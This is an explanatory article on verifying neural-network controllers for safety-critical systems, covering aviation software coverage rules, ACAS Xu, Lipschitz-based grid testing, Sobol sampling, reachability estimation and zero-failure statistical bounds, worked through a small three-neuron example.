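# Verification and validation of neural networks in safety-critical control: what sampling, statistical testing and formal proof can guarantee

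## What must be shown before a neural network may control something dangerous?

Verification and validation of neural networks means finding out whether a trained network is safe to use in a machine whose failure could kill someone. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies of the problem and named cars, industrial process control, power grids and medical devices as the main areas of use. Engineers write most safety-critical software line by line from a list of requirements, but a network's behaviour comes from training, which produces a large set of numbers. The usual methods of checking software reveal little about these numbers.

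### Networks and specifications

For safety analysis, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the desired ones on a set of examples. If training ends before the network goes into service, the same input always gives the same output. Some networks keep learning in use, and Zhang and Li note that these need checks during operation because the function keeps changing.

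A network small enough to write out has one input *x*, three ReLU neurons and one output *y*:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 4.2) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 4.5) + max(0, *x* − 4.8)

Suppose *x* is a sensor reading between 0 and 10, *y* is a steering correction, and a correction above 0.1 is dangerous. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Here it is "for every *x* from 0 to 10, *y* is at most 0.1". Research tools use a format with a pre-condition on the inputs and a post-condition on the outputs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). An input that meets the pre-condition but breaks the post-condition is a counterexample.

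Verification means checking that the network, or the system around it, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system meet the real need when the system is used. In the NASA report *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (2002), Mackall, Nelson and Schumman describe verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product". A network can pass verification and still be unsafe, for example if its specification allows a correction of 0.1 and that turns out to be too large on a wet road.

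A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and its operating distribution is how often each input occurs there. The operating domain of a collision-avoidance system includes two aircraft closing head-on at short range, although most flights never come near such a situation. The failure probability is the chance that the network violates the specification on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so it can rise or fall when traffic changes, even if the network's weights stay the same.

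### How engineers assure conventional software

In civil aviation the main guidance on software is DO-178, from RTCA, an American association of aeronautical organisations. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the American regulator, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the rules. The guidance consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence a developer must produce. The software's level, from D up to A, depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, and determines how much the developer must do.

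The method depends on traceability, which links high-level requirements to more detailed ones and those to code. Reviewers trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find code that may do something nobody intended. Test cases also come from the requirements, so they may never run code that no requirement mentions.

Structural coverage closes part of the gap by measuring how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the grades for DO-178B, the previous version. Statement coverage, required for levels A to C, means that the tests run every statement at least once. This is a weak requirement because it can miss errors in the logic. In the tutorial's example, a line divides *z* by *x* if *x* > 1 **and** *y* = 0.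 A test with *x* = 2 and *y* = 0 runs the division, but it would also do so if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage, required for levels A and B, means that the tests make every decision come out both true and false.

Level A software must also reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. For "A or B", three tests suffice: A alone true, B alone true, and both false. A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of airborne code that found decisions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

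None of this proves the absence of faults, and Hayhurst and colleagues do not claim that it does. The argument is that if tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that the tests reached all the code, an unintended function is less likely to go undetected.

### Why this breaks down for trained weights

The code that evaluates a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds, and replaces negative sums with zero. In the small network above, testing *x* = 0 makes all three sums negative, and testing *x* = 10 makes all three positive. Together, these two tests run every statement and cover both outcomes of the one real decision, whether a sum is negative. Because that decision has a single condition, they also satisfy MC/DC. Both tests return *y* = 0, which is safe.

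At *x* = 4.5, however, the output is 0.3, three times the limit, and every input between 4.3 and 4.7 violates the specification. The fault is in the constants, not the code, and structural coverage measures nothing about constants. Mackall and colleagues made this distinction in 2002, when they wrote that verifying the code concerns the network's software and not its training.

Traceability also fails for neural networks. A reviewer can trace a programmer's condition, such as *x* > 1, back to a requirement, but can't do the same for one weight among thousands. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with the governance of AI, quotes a European study of design assurance for neural networks that calls the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats trained networks as though the same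 input might give different outputs, which is wrong for a network with fixed weights. The behaviour of such a network is repeatable but can't be explained line by line, so the assurance has to come from the behaviour of the whole function.

### NASA's early work

Aviation engineers faced this problem with a flying aircraft around 2000. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks to keep an aircraft controllable after damage such as a stuck rudder or a missing surface. One network, with its weights fixed before flight, approximated 26 coefficients that describe the aircraft's stability and its response to the controls. NASA flew this network on an F-15B. The design also included a network that learned in flight. Mackall and colleagues wrote a guide to certifying such systems, but it mostly covered the fixed network because its expected outputs can be computed in advance.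 Methods for networks that learn in flight still needed research.

They recommend that the training examples cover the entire domain and that their number be roughly the number of weights divided by the tolerable error, so an error of 1 per cent requires about a hundred examples per weight. They warn that a low mean squared error does not show that the network has learned adequately over the whole flight envelope (the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly). For example, if the correct output of the three-neuron network is zero everywhere, its root-mean-square error over the range is only about 0.04, even though its error exceeds the limit of 0.1 at some points.

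The team's sample data show careful testing. The training set included sideslip angles of 2, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees, among others, and the test set included the midpoints, 3.5, 6.25 and 8.75. These tests would have revealed a network that behaved wildly at the midpoints, but they could have missed a narrower fault between a training point and a test point. The team also trained and tested the network over a wider envelope than it flew in, which kept the flights away from the edges of the training range.

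### ACAS Xu

Research since then has relied heavily on one example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in the ACAS X family. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its designers derived the advice from a model of encounters rather than writing it as rules. The model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to later situations with given probabilities and each outcome has a cost. From this model they computed in advance a score for every advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in a very large table. In flight, the system finds the entry nearest to the measured situation and gives the advisory with the best score.

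Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

Designers turned to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance because lookup tables took too much memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that even a thinned-out table held five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers, and took over 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and existing ones have room for a table of only about 120 megabytes. A network trained to imitate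 the table needed 2.4 megabytes, but it ran fifty times slower than a table lookup, too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders every second. The designers therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks that most later work has used, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and some 13,000 weights and biases.

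The replacement did well in simulation. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues measured a probability of a near mid-air collision of 1.451 in 10,000 for the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 for the table, a difference small enough that chance might explain it. The table issued an alert in two-thirds of these simulated encounters, so neither figure describes the risk in ordinary flying. Julian and colleagues say that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

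An average can hide large differences between advisories. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent where it orders a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the tables rather than from the training. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe the networks as a compression of an early version of the system, and the tables that Boniol and colleagues used are several times larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe. The operational system still runs on certified tables. The networks remain a research object, but they are useful because they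 are small, public and realistic.

### Three kinds of statement

Evidence about a network can support three kinds of statement, which are easy to mistake for one another.

A **universal guarantee** states that every input in a given set meets the specification. Mathematical proof can establish one, and researchers have proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A tool that attempts such a proof may instead find a counterexample or run out of time without reaching an answer. If the set is finite, checking every member also provides the guarantee. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for collision avoidance by running the network on every entry of the table and storing each disagreement, so that the system can fall back on the stored answer. The guarantee covers only the table's entries, so it applies in flight only if the system rounds each measurement to an entry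 before the network receives it.

A **statistical bound** is an upper limit on the failure probability, given with a stated confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, if engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, at least 95 in 100 campaigns would give a true bound. Some inputs may still cause failures, provided they are rare, and the bound holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. In aviation, the limit for the most serious failures is around one in a billion flight hours.

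A clean test record means that the testers looked for failures and found none. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, statistical verification gives probabilistic guarantees, and formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly.

The three-neuron network can pass a series of tests and still be faulty. If a tester tries *x* = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, all eleven outputs are zero and the network passes. The universal guarantee is still false, because *x* = 4.5 is a counterexample. The results also give no useful statistical bound, because the failure probability depends on the sensor readings in service. It is 4 per cent if the readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, but at least 90 per cent if the machine spends nine-tenths of its working life with readings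 between 4.3 and 4.7. The eleven results are identical in both cases. Drawing the eleven points at random from the even spread would connect the tests to a distribution, but 64 per cent of such test sets would still miss the fault.

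## How many test points would it take to cover every possible input?

The eleven tests of the three-neuron network left gaps one unit wide, and a fault 0.4 wide fitted inside one of them. More tests would narrow the gaps but never close them, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 10. Tests can still rule out a fault between two neighbouring points if engineers know how steeply the output can change. An output that changes slowly enough cannot rise past the limit and fall back before the next test point.

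### From tested points to the points between them

A Lipschitz constant *L* is a bound on how much the output can change per unit change of the input. For any two inputs, the outputs differ by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs. Suppose the specification is *f*(*x*) ≤ *c* for every input, and testers have run the network at enough points that every input lies within a distance *ρ* of one of them. Take any input *x*, and let *t* be the tested point nearest to it. Then

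*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*t*) + *Lρ* ≤ (largest tested value) + *Lρ*

If the right-hand side is at most *c*, a finite number of tests has guaranteed that every input meets the specification, since the argument works for any *x*. If it is larger than *c* and no tested point broke the limit, whether every input meets the specification remains unknown until the testers use a finer grid or find a smaller valid *L*.

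The output of the three-neuron network is flat up to *x* = 4.2, rises with slope 1 to 4.5, falls with slope −1 to 4.8, and is flat again after that, so *L* = 1. In the eleven tests, *ρ* was 0.5 and the largest tested value was 0. The tests therefore prove only that the output never exceeds 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.1. Proving that the output stays within the limit would take a *ρ* of 0.1, or 50 points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 9.9. One of those points is 4.5, where the output is 0.3, so the tests would find the fault. Any other grid this fine would also find it, because at least one point would be within 0.1 of the peak, where the output is at least 0.2.

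### Growth with the number of inputs

If each of several inputs is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the operating domain is a unit cube with one dimension per input. The distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. If *L* is 10 and the largest tested value is 0.1 below the limit, *Lρ* can be at most 0.1, so *ρ* can be at most 0.01. Each test then covers a stretch of 0.02 along every axis, so 50 points per axis are enough.

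Two inputs need 50² = 2,500 tests. Five inputs need 50⁵, about 3 × 10⁸, and ten inputs need 50¹⁰, about 10¹⁷. A computer that runs a million tests a second would finish the five-input grid in about five minutes and the ten-input grid in about 3,100 years. Halving the margin doubles the number of points per axis, which multiplies the total by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

No arrangement of the points can reduce these numbers. Each test covers a small cube with sides of 0.02, so filling the unit cube takes at least 50 to the power of the number of inputs tests. With fewer tests, some input point lies more than 0.01 from all of them. A function that equals *c* − 0.1 at every tested point and rises with slope 10 in between would exceed *c* at that uncovered point, yet have the same Lipschitz constant and test results as a safe function. Doing better requires information beyond the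 test results and one value of *L*, such as the network's weights, which formal verification uses.

### Zakrzewski's method for aircraft fuel gauges

Fuel gauging has few inputs, so the number of test points stays manageable. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes, and the fuel surface tilts as the aircraft pitches and rolls, so software often uses a look-up table to convert three numbers describing the surface's position into a quantity of fuel. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aircraft equipment maker Goodrich, proposed replacing large tables with more compact neural networks. The risk was overtraining, where a network fits its training examples closely but is inaccurate between them. In *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) measured the difference between the network and the table on a uniform grid, then used the maximum rate at which each function can change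 to bound the difference between grid points.

Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives the full procedure. Zakrzewski argues that a regulator that can certify a lookup table should be able to certify a network with fixed weights, because the network is just as repeatable. The engineers first set lower and upper limits for every input, and the software moves any reading outside them to an allowed value. They then divide the resulting box into small rectangular cells, run the network at every corner, and calculate an upper and a lower bound for each cell. The highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound hold for the whole box.

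With one input, each cell is an interval with a tested value at each end. From each end, the output can rise or fall at a rate of at most *L*, so the possible values form a cone that opens towards the other end. The output must lie inside both cones, so the highest point they share is the upper bound. For the three-neuron network, the cones from *x* = 4 and *x* = 5 cross at a height of 0.5, as before.

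Zakrzewski compares the network with the table using a sharper bound that also uses the slopes of both functions at the corners. The bound is the sum of three terms: the average error at the corners, an allowance for the slope of the error there, and an allowance for how fast the slopes can change. The third term shrinks with the square of the cell size, so cells a tenth as wide make it a hundred times smaller. The slope of the table's interpolated surface jumps at the table's own grid lines, so the test grid has to include those lines. If the bounds are too wide, the engineers shrink the cells and recalculate, reusing the values they already have.

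The patent's second case is harder because the network does more than imitate a table. It estimates fuel mass from noisy, partly redundant sensor readings of pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. A grid over every combination of readings would be huge and mostly wasted, since most combinations never occur in a real tank. Zakrzewski instead puts the grid over the states of the tank: two angles for the aircraft's attitude, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. For each state, a simulation calculates the sensor readings and the true fuel mass.

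The engineers can pass the simulated readings through the network to get the estimate as a function of the tank's state, then compare it with the true mass cell by cell. Multiplying the sensors' Lipschitz constant by the network's gives a Lipschitz constant for this function. Noise adds a separate term, which is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the largest distance the noise can shift the readings.

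The grid verifies the network for every possible input, but only against a simulated tank, so the simulation must be validated separately. Zakrzewski says that if the simulation is inaccurate, the network will be too. Engineers can widen the noise limits to cover the mismatch between the simulation and the real tank, but certification may then have to extend to the simulation and the physical sensors.

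In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) extended the bounds to multilayer networks built from polynomials, which also replaced look-up tables. A polynomial can become steeper without limit as its input grows, so its Lipschitz constant usually exists only on a bounded domain. At the time, the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on these methods for use on flight-control networks.

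Twenty years later, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) returned to the fuel gauge in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* and identified three limits of Zakrzewski's sensor method. It covered only networks with one hidden layer, it used look-up tables in place of the tank's physics, and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their own method uses no grid and instead gives an optimiser the network together with a conservative approximation of the physics.

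Sidrane and colleagues also had to handle noise with no firm upper limit. In an example with two distance sensors, they cut the noise off at three standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, this range covers 99.73 per cent of cases for one sensor and 99.46 per cent for two independent ones. By the same arithmetic, ten independent sensors would leave nearly 3 per cent of cases outside the guarantee.

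### Why the Lipschitz constant is hard to find

The grid argument depends on the value of *L*. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either active or inactive, and while the same neurons stay active, the output has a constant slope. The smallest valid *L* is the steepest of these slopes. The three-neuron network has eight conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only four occur. If the first and third neurons were active without the second, the slope would be 2, but that would require *x* to be both above 4.8 and below 4.5. An exact calculation of *L* has to rule out the combinations that can't occur, and each extra neuron doubles the number of conceivable combinations. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Algorithms can skip most of them, but no known algorithm is fast for every network.

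Zakrzewski avoids the search by using formulas that need only the weights. One of them, for a network with a single hidden layer, multiplies the length of each neuron's input weight vector by the size of its output weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU. For the three-neuron network this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, when the true value is 1. The result is too high because the formula allows for all three neurons pushing the output in the same direction, while the neuron with the weight of −2 works against the other two.

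A loose bound is still valid, but it requires more test points. With *L* = 4, the three-neuron network needs 200 test points instead of 50. For a network with five inputs, a value four times too large multiplies the number of tests by 4⁵, or 1,024. Depth makes this worse, because the easily computed bound for a deep network is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each of six layers doubled the estimate, *L* would be 64 times too large, and a grid over five inputs would need about a billion times as many points.

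One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each cell, since, as Zakrzewski points out, most neurons never reach their steepest slope within a small cell. This works particularly well for the S-shaped activation functions in his examples, which flatten out at both ends. In the three-neuron network it helps on one side only. Below 4.2 every neuron outputs zero, so the bound falls to zero. Above 4.8 all three are active, and the formula still gives 4 even though the network's output is flat.

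The steepest slope between any two tested points can underestimate *L*. The eleven tests of the three-neuron network all returned zero, so this estimate would be *L* = 0, and the grid argument would then lead to the false conclusion that the output is zero everywhere. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that such sampled estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. They add that valid bounds for neural networks can take a lot of computation or be much too high.

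Researchers still use the idea well beyond fuel gauges. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to get guarantees from recorded data when no reliable model of a system exists. It lists Lipschitz continuity as one of three main sources of such guarantees, alongside statistics and structural properties such as monotonicity. Methods that divide a system's states and inputs into cells still need a number of cells that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

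### Evenly spread samples

When a full grid is too large, testers can spread fewer points as evenly as possible. Random points clump in some places and leave gaps in others. A Sobol sequence, published by Ilya Sobol in 1967, is a fixed list of points that fills the cube evenly as more of them are used. For one input it can run 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, so that each new point after the first two falls in the middle of a gap. Other inputs use the same fractions in different orders, chosen so that the points also cover combinations of inputs evenly.

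A grid of 50 by 50 points tests only 50 different values of each input, while 2,500 Sobol points test 2,500. This is an advantage if the output depends mainly on one input. Testers can also add points to a Sobol sequence without starting again. On the three-neuron network, the first eight Sobol points miss the fault, but the first sixteen include *x* = 4.375, where the output is 0.175.

However, the minimum of 50 points per axis holds for any arrangement of points, including evenly spaced ones such as a Sobol sequence. With 30 inputs, dividing each axis in half creates 2³⁰ regions, so testing just one point in each would take about a billion tests.

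SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, took part in the 2025 verification competition. It runs the network on Sobol points, uses a local optimiser to push the highest outputs higher and the lowest lower, and treats the result as the full output range. If this range violates the specification, the tool has a counterexample; otherwise, it reports that the property holds. Kaulen and colleagues call a report that the property holds "high-confidence but unsound", because the network may produce a higher output somewhere the samples didn't reach.

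The competition organisers could check these answers against those of other tools that worked on the same problems. Where tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation if the tool could produce a valid counterexample. In the main track, they counted 55 of SobolBox's answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The number rose to 437 when they accepted counterexamples with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They allowed this tolerance because rounding differs between computers, so a counterexample that breaks the limit on one machine may fall just short of it on another.

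The whole increase came from one set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, in which each network has 30 inputs. There the count rose from 21 under the exact rule to 403 under the tolerant rule, and the organisers accepted 413 of SobolBox's reports that a property held, down from 795. Rounding may decide some of these cases, so 437 is not a count of dangerous oversights, but a claim that no input fails has to be right in close cases too.

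SobolBox was much better at finding violations when the network had fewer inputs. On the ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, it found 43 of the 47 known violations. On the sentence problems, it found 215, while the competition's winning verifier found 647. The networks and time limits also differed, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole gap.

In another set of problems, the networks encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables. A violation occurs only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the combination makes the formula true. Each counterexample is therefore a single corner of the input cube, and there can be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ corners to check. Of the fifty problems that contained a violation, SobolBox found violations in ten, and four of the verifiers found them in all fifty.

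### Sampling the states a system can reach

Engineers often care more about where a controller takes the machine than about any single output. The reachable set is the set of all states that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Proof methods can enclose it, but they require more computation as the number of state variables grows. Engineers can use less computation by drawing starting states at random, simulating each one for a fixed time, and estimating the set from the endpoints. Liu and colleagues studied how many endpoints are needed for an accurate estimate.

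Guarantees for such estimates usually concern probability, for example that the estimate misses at most 1 per cent of endpoints. An estimate can meet that guarantee and still miss a distant region. Suppose one simulated drone flight in a thousand ends beside a mast, far from all the others. An estimate that leaves out the mast misses only 0.1 per cent of endpoints, but it wrongly implies that the drone cannot reach the mast. There is about a 74 per cent chance that none of 300 random flights would end there.

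Liu and colleagues therefore ask for geometric accuracy. Every reachable state must lie within a distance *r* of the estimate, and every point of the estimate must lie within *r* of a reachable state. Random sampling can achieve this only if no part of the reachable set is too unlikely to appear in the sample, and their conditions ensure that:

- The starting set has the same volume as a ball of radius *R* and has no thin spikes. A ball of some fixed size must fit inside it against every point of its boundary.
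- The state's rate of change depends only on the current state and has a Lipschitz constant *L*. Over a time *T*, two trajectories can then move apart by a factor of at most eᴸᵀ.
- The sampling density never falls below a fixed fraction *q* of the uniform density anywhere in the starting set.

Under these conditions, every trajectory that starts within *r*/eᴸᵀ of a reachable endpoint's starting state must finish within *r* of that endpoint. The spike condition guarantees that this region of starting states has nonzero volume, so the density condition sets a minimum probability that a sample falls in it. With enough samples, every part of the reachable set will probably contain a sampled endpoint.

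The density condition matters in practice. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues drew a million starting points from a disc of radius 1 and estimated the set they reached. With uniform sampling, one estimator's average error was about 0.007. The error was 0.18 when the sampling density fell to zero at the edge of the disc, in proportion to the fourth power of the distance from the edge. Samples from normal operation often become sparser towards the extremes, where the limits of safe behaviour tend to lie.

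Let *n* be the number of state variables, let *δ* be the accepted chance that the estimate is wrong, and write *A* for (*R*eᴸᵀ/*r*)ⁿ. The upper bound says that this many independent samples are enough for every reachable state to lie within *r* of the estimate:

*N* = (4ⁿ*A*/*q*) · [ln(8ⁿ*A*) + ln(1/*δ*)]

It assumes that the estimate contains all the sampled endpoints. How far the estimate extends beyond the true set depends on how it fills the space between those endpoints.

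The lower bound says that with fewer samples than

*N* = (*A*/2ⁿ⁺¹) · ln(1/(2*δ*))

every method of estimation fails on some system that meets the conditions, with a probability greater than *δ*. The proof uses two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole, with the holes in different places. The samples can tell the two apart only if one of them lands in the other set's hole, and in high dimensions a small hole takes up a minute share of the volume. The result applies when *r* is small enough compared with the ball in the spike condition, and that ball is at most a quarter as wide as the starting set.

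If *LT* = 1, trajectories can separate by a factor of about 2.7. With *R*/*r* = 10 and *δ* = 0.05, the lower bound is then about 7 × 10⁶ samples for six state variables and about 5 × 10¹³ for twelve. At a million simulations a second, that many samples would take about seven seconds for six variables and about a year and a half for twelve.

These are minimum numbers for the worst case. With uniform sampling, the upper bound is about 6 × 10¹³ for six variables and 2 × 10²⁶ for twelve, which leaves a very wide range between the lower and upper bounds. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which refers to how they grow as *r* shrinks. The gap between the constants in the two bounds widens quickly as *n* rises.

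A particular system may need far fewer samples than the worst case. The number depends on how strongly the system spreads nearby states apart, so a controller that draws them together reduces it. The lower bound assumes independent samples, so it does not cover adaptive sampling, in which earlier results determine where to sample next. Liu and colleagues tested adaptive sampling only by experiment.

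Simulations of robot arms with two, three and four joints (four, six and eight state variables) compared uniform sampling with an adaptive method, which adjusts starting states so that they lead to endpoints far from those already found. At the measured rates, halving the error under uniform sampling took about 12 times as many samples with four variables and about 65 times as many with eight. The adaptive method was more efficient in every case, but the required increase in samples still grew with the number of variables, from about 7 times with four to about 23 times with eight. With very few samples, it could cover the set of endpoints less well than uniform sampling, because it crowded the samples into a few extreme directions.

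## What does a run of random tests without a failure prove?

A practical number of random tests can bound how often a network fails, even though it can't cover a large input space. The number needed does not grow with the number of inputs. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) therefore proposed replacing the grid with random test points.

A patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004), notes that the random method needs the same number of test points for a network with 2 inputs as for one with 200, although each evaluation takes longer in a larger network.

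Random testing needs fewer tests than a grid because it can only show that few inputs fail, whereas a grid with a valid Lipschitz constant can show that none do.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the unknown failure probability. One random test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* were *ε* or more, this would be at most (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. Engineers therefore choose *N* large enough that

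(1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is the chance they accept of being misled. If all *N* tests pass, they conclude with confidence 1 − *δ* that *p* is below *ε*. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*N* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ ln(1/*δ*) / *ε*

Showing with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs fail (*ε* = 10⁻⁴, *δ* = 0.01) requires *N* = 46,050 random tests without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after *N* passes is about 3/*N*. The three-neuron network fails on 4 per cent of evenly spread inputs, so 11 random tests would miss the fault 64 per cent of the time, and 113 would miss it 1 per cent of the time.

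Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.99 per cent only doubles *N*, whereas lowering the bound on the failure probability by a factor of a hundred requires a hundred times as many tests.

Zakrzewski used grids of 1 to 10 million points for fuel gauges. About 14 million random points without a failure would show, with 99.9999 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below one in a million. The two methods take about the same amount of computation here, but the grid result covers every state of the simulated tank.

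Confidence is a property of the test procedure, not the probability that *p* is below *ε* for the network that has just passed. Suppose every network a company builds fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. Only about one network in 10,000 would pass 46,050 tests, so the procedure would rarely mislead anyone, but the bound would be false for every network that passed.

To get a probability for one network, engineers must assume how plausible each value of *p* was before the tests. Zakrzewski works through the case where all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After *N* passes, the chance that the network fails on the next input is then 1/(*N* + 2), or about 1 in 46,000 in the example. Zakrzewski considers this starting assumption very conservative, since it makes a network that fails on 95 per cent of inputs as plausible as one that fails on 5 per cent. Engineers who trust the training more can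 assume that *p* is below some limit, which lowers the estimate, but if they set the limit too low, no later evidence can correct it.

### Why zero failures need so few tests

The usual way to estimate a probability from samples is much more expensive. Hoeffding's inequality, which Zakrzewski calls the Chernoff bound, says that the observed fraction of failures falls more than *ε* below the true probability with a chance of at most

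e^(−2*Nε*²)

Setting this equal to *δ* gives *N* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²). For *ε* = 10⁻⁴ and 99 per cent confidence, that is about 230 million tests, 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule needs. For 46,050 passes, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the failure probability is below about 0.7 per cent.

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every value of *p*, including one half, where the results vary most. The observed fraction of failures has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). This is 0.5/√*N* for a network that fails half the time, but about 0.01/√*N*, fifty times smaller, for one that fails once in 10,000 inputs. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would fail 4.6 times on average in 46,050 tests, so a run without failures would be unlikely.

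According to Zakrzewski, this made the method practical. With both *ε* and *δ* at 10⁻⁹, the general bound requires about 10¹⁹ samples, which would take over 300,000 years at a microsecond each. The zero-failure rule requires about 2 × 10¹⁰, which would take less than six hours. Real evaluations often take longer than a microsecond. Also, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per input is not the same as one failure in a billion flight hours, because a network may run many times a second.

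### When some tests fail

If *k* of the *N* tests fail, engineers can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly *δ*:

Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = *δ*, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *N* tests fail. When *k* is 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. At 99 per cent confidence it gives these results:

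| Failures observed | Upper bound on *p* after 46,050 tests | Tests needed to show *p* < 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 | 1.44 in 10,000 | about 66,400 |
| 2 | 1.83 in 10,000 | about 84,100 |
| 5 | 2.85 in 10,000 | about 131,100 |
| 10 | 4.37 in 10,000 | about 201,400 |

Engineers must fix the number of tests and the number of failures they will tolerate before they start. Suppose they plan 46,050 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure, and extend the campaign to 66,400 tests in the hope of seeing no more. This gives a network that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 inputs a second chance to pass, and raises its probability of passing from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

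A tolerated failure is also a known counterexample. The bound means that such inputs are rare, not that the failure is harmless, so someone still has to investigate it.

### The faults that random tests miss

Suppose a network with ten inputs fails only when every input lies within a particular tenth of its range. If the inputs are evenly spread, each random test has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, of triggering the fault. A run of 46,050 random tests has about a 1 in 217,000 chance of finding it. Finding it with 99 per cent probability would take 46 billion tests.

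A grid with ten points per axis would be sure to hit this fault, because the points are a tenth of the range apart, but it would need 10 billion tests. Random testing does not make narrow faults easier to find. It needs fewer tests because a run without a failure does not rule them out.

If the network's ten inputs are spread evenly in service, one combination in 10 billion will trigger the fault. The fault may occur far more often if the inputs tend to change together, as speed, distance and angle do during an emergency.

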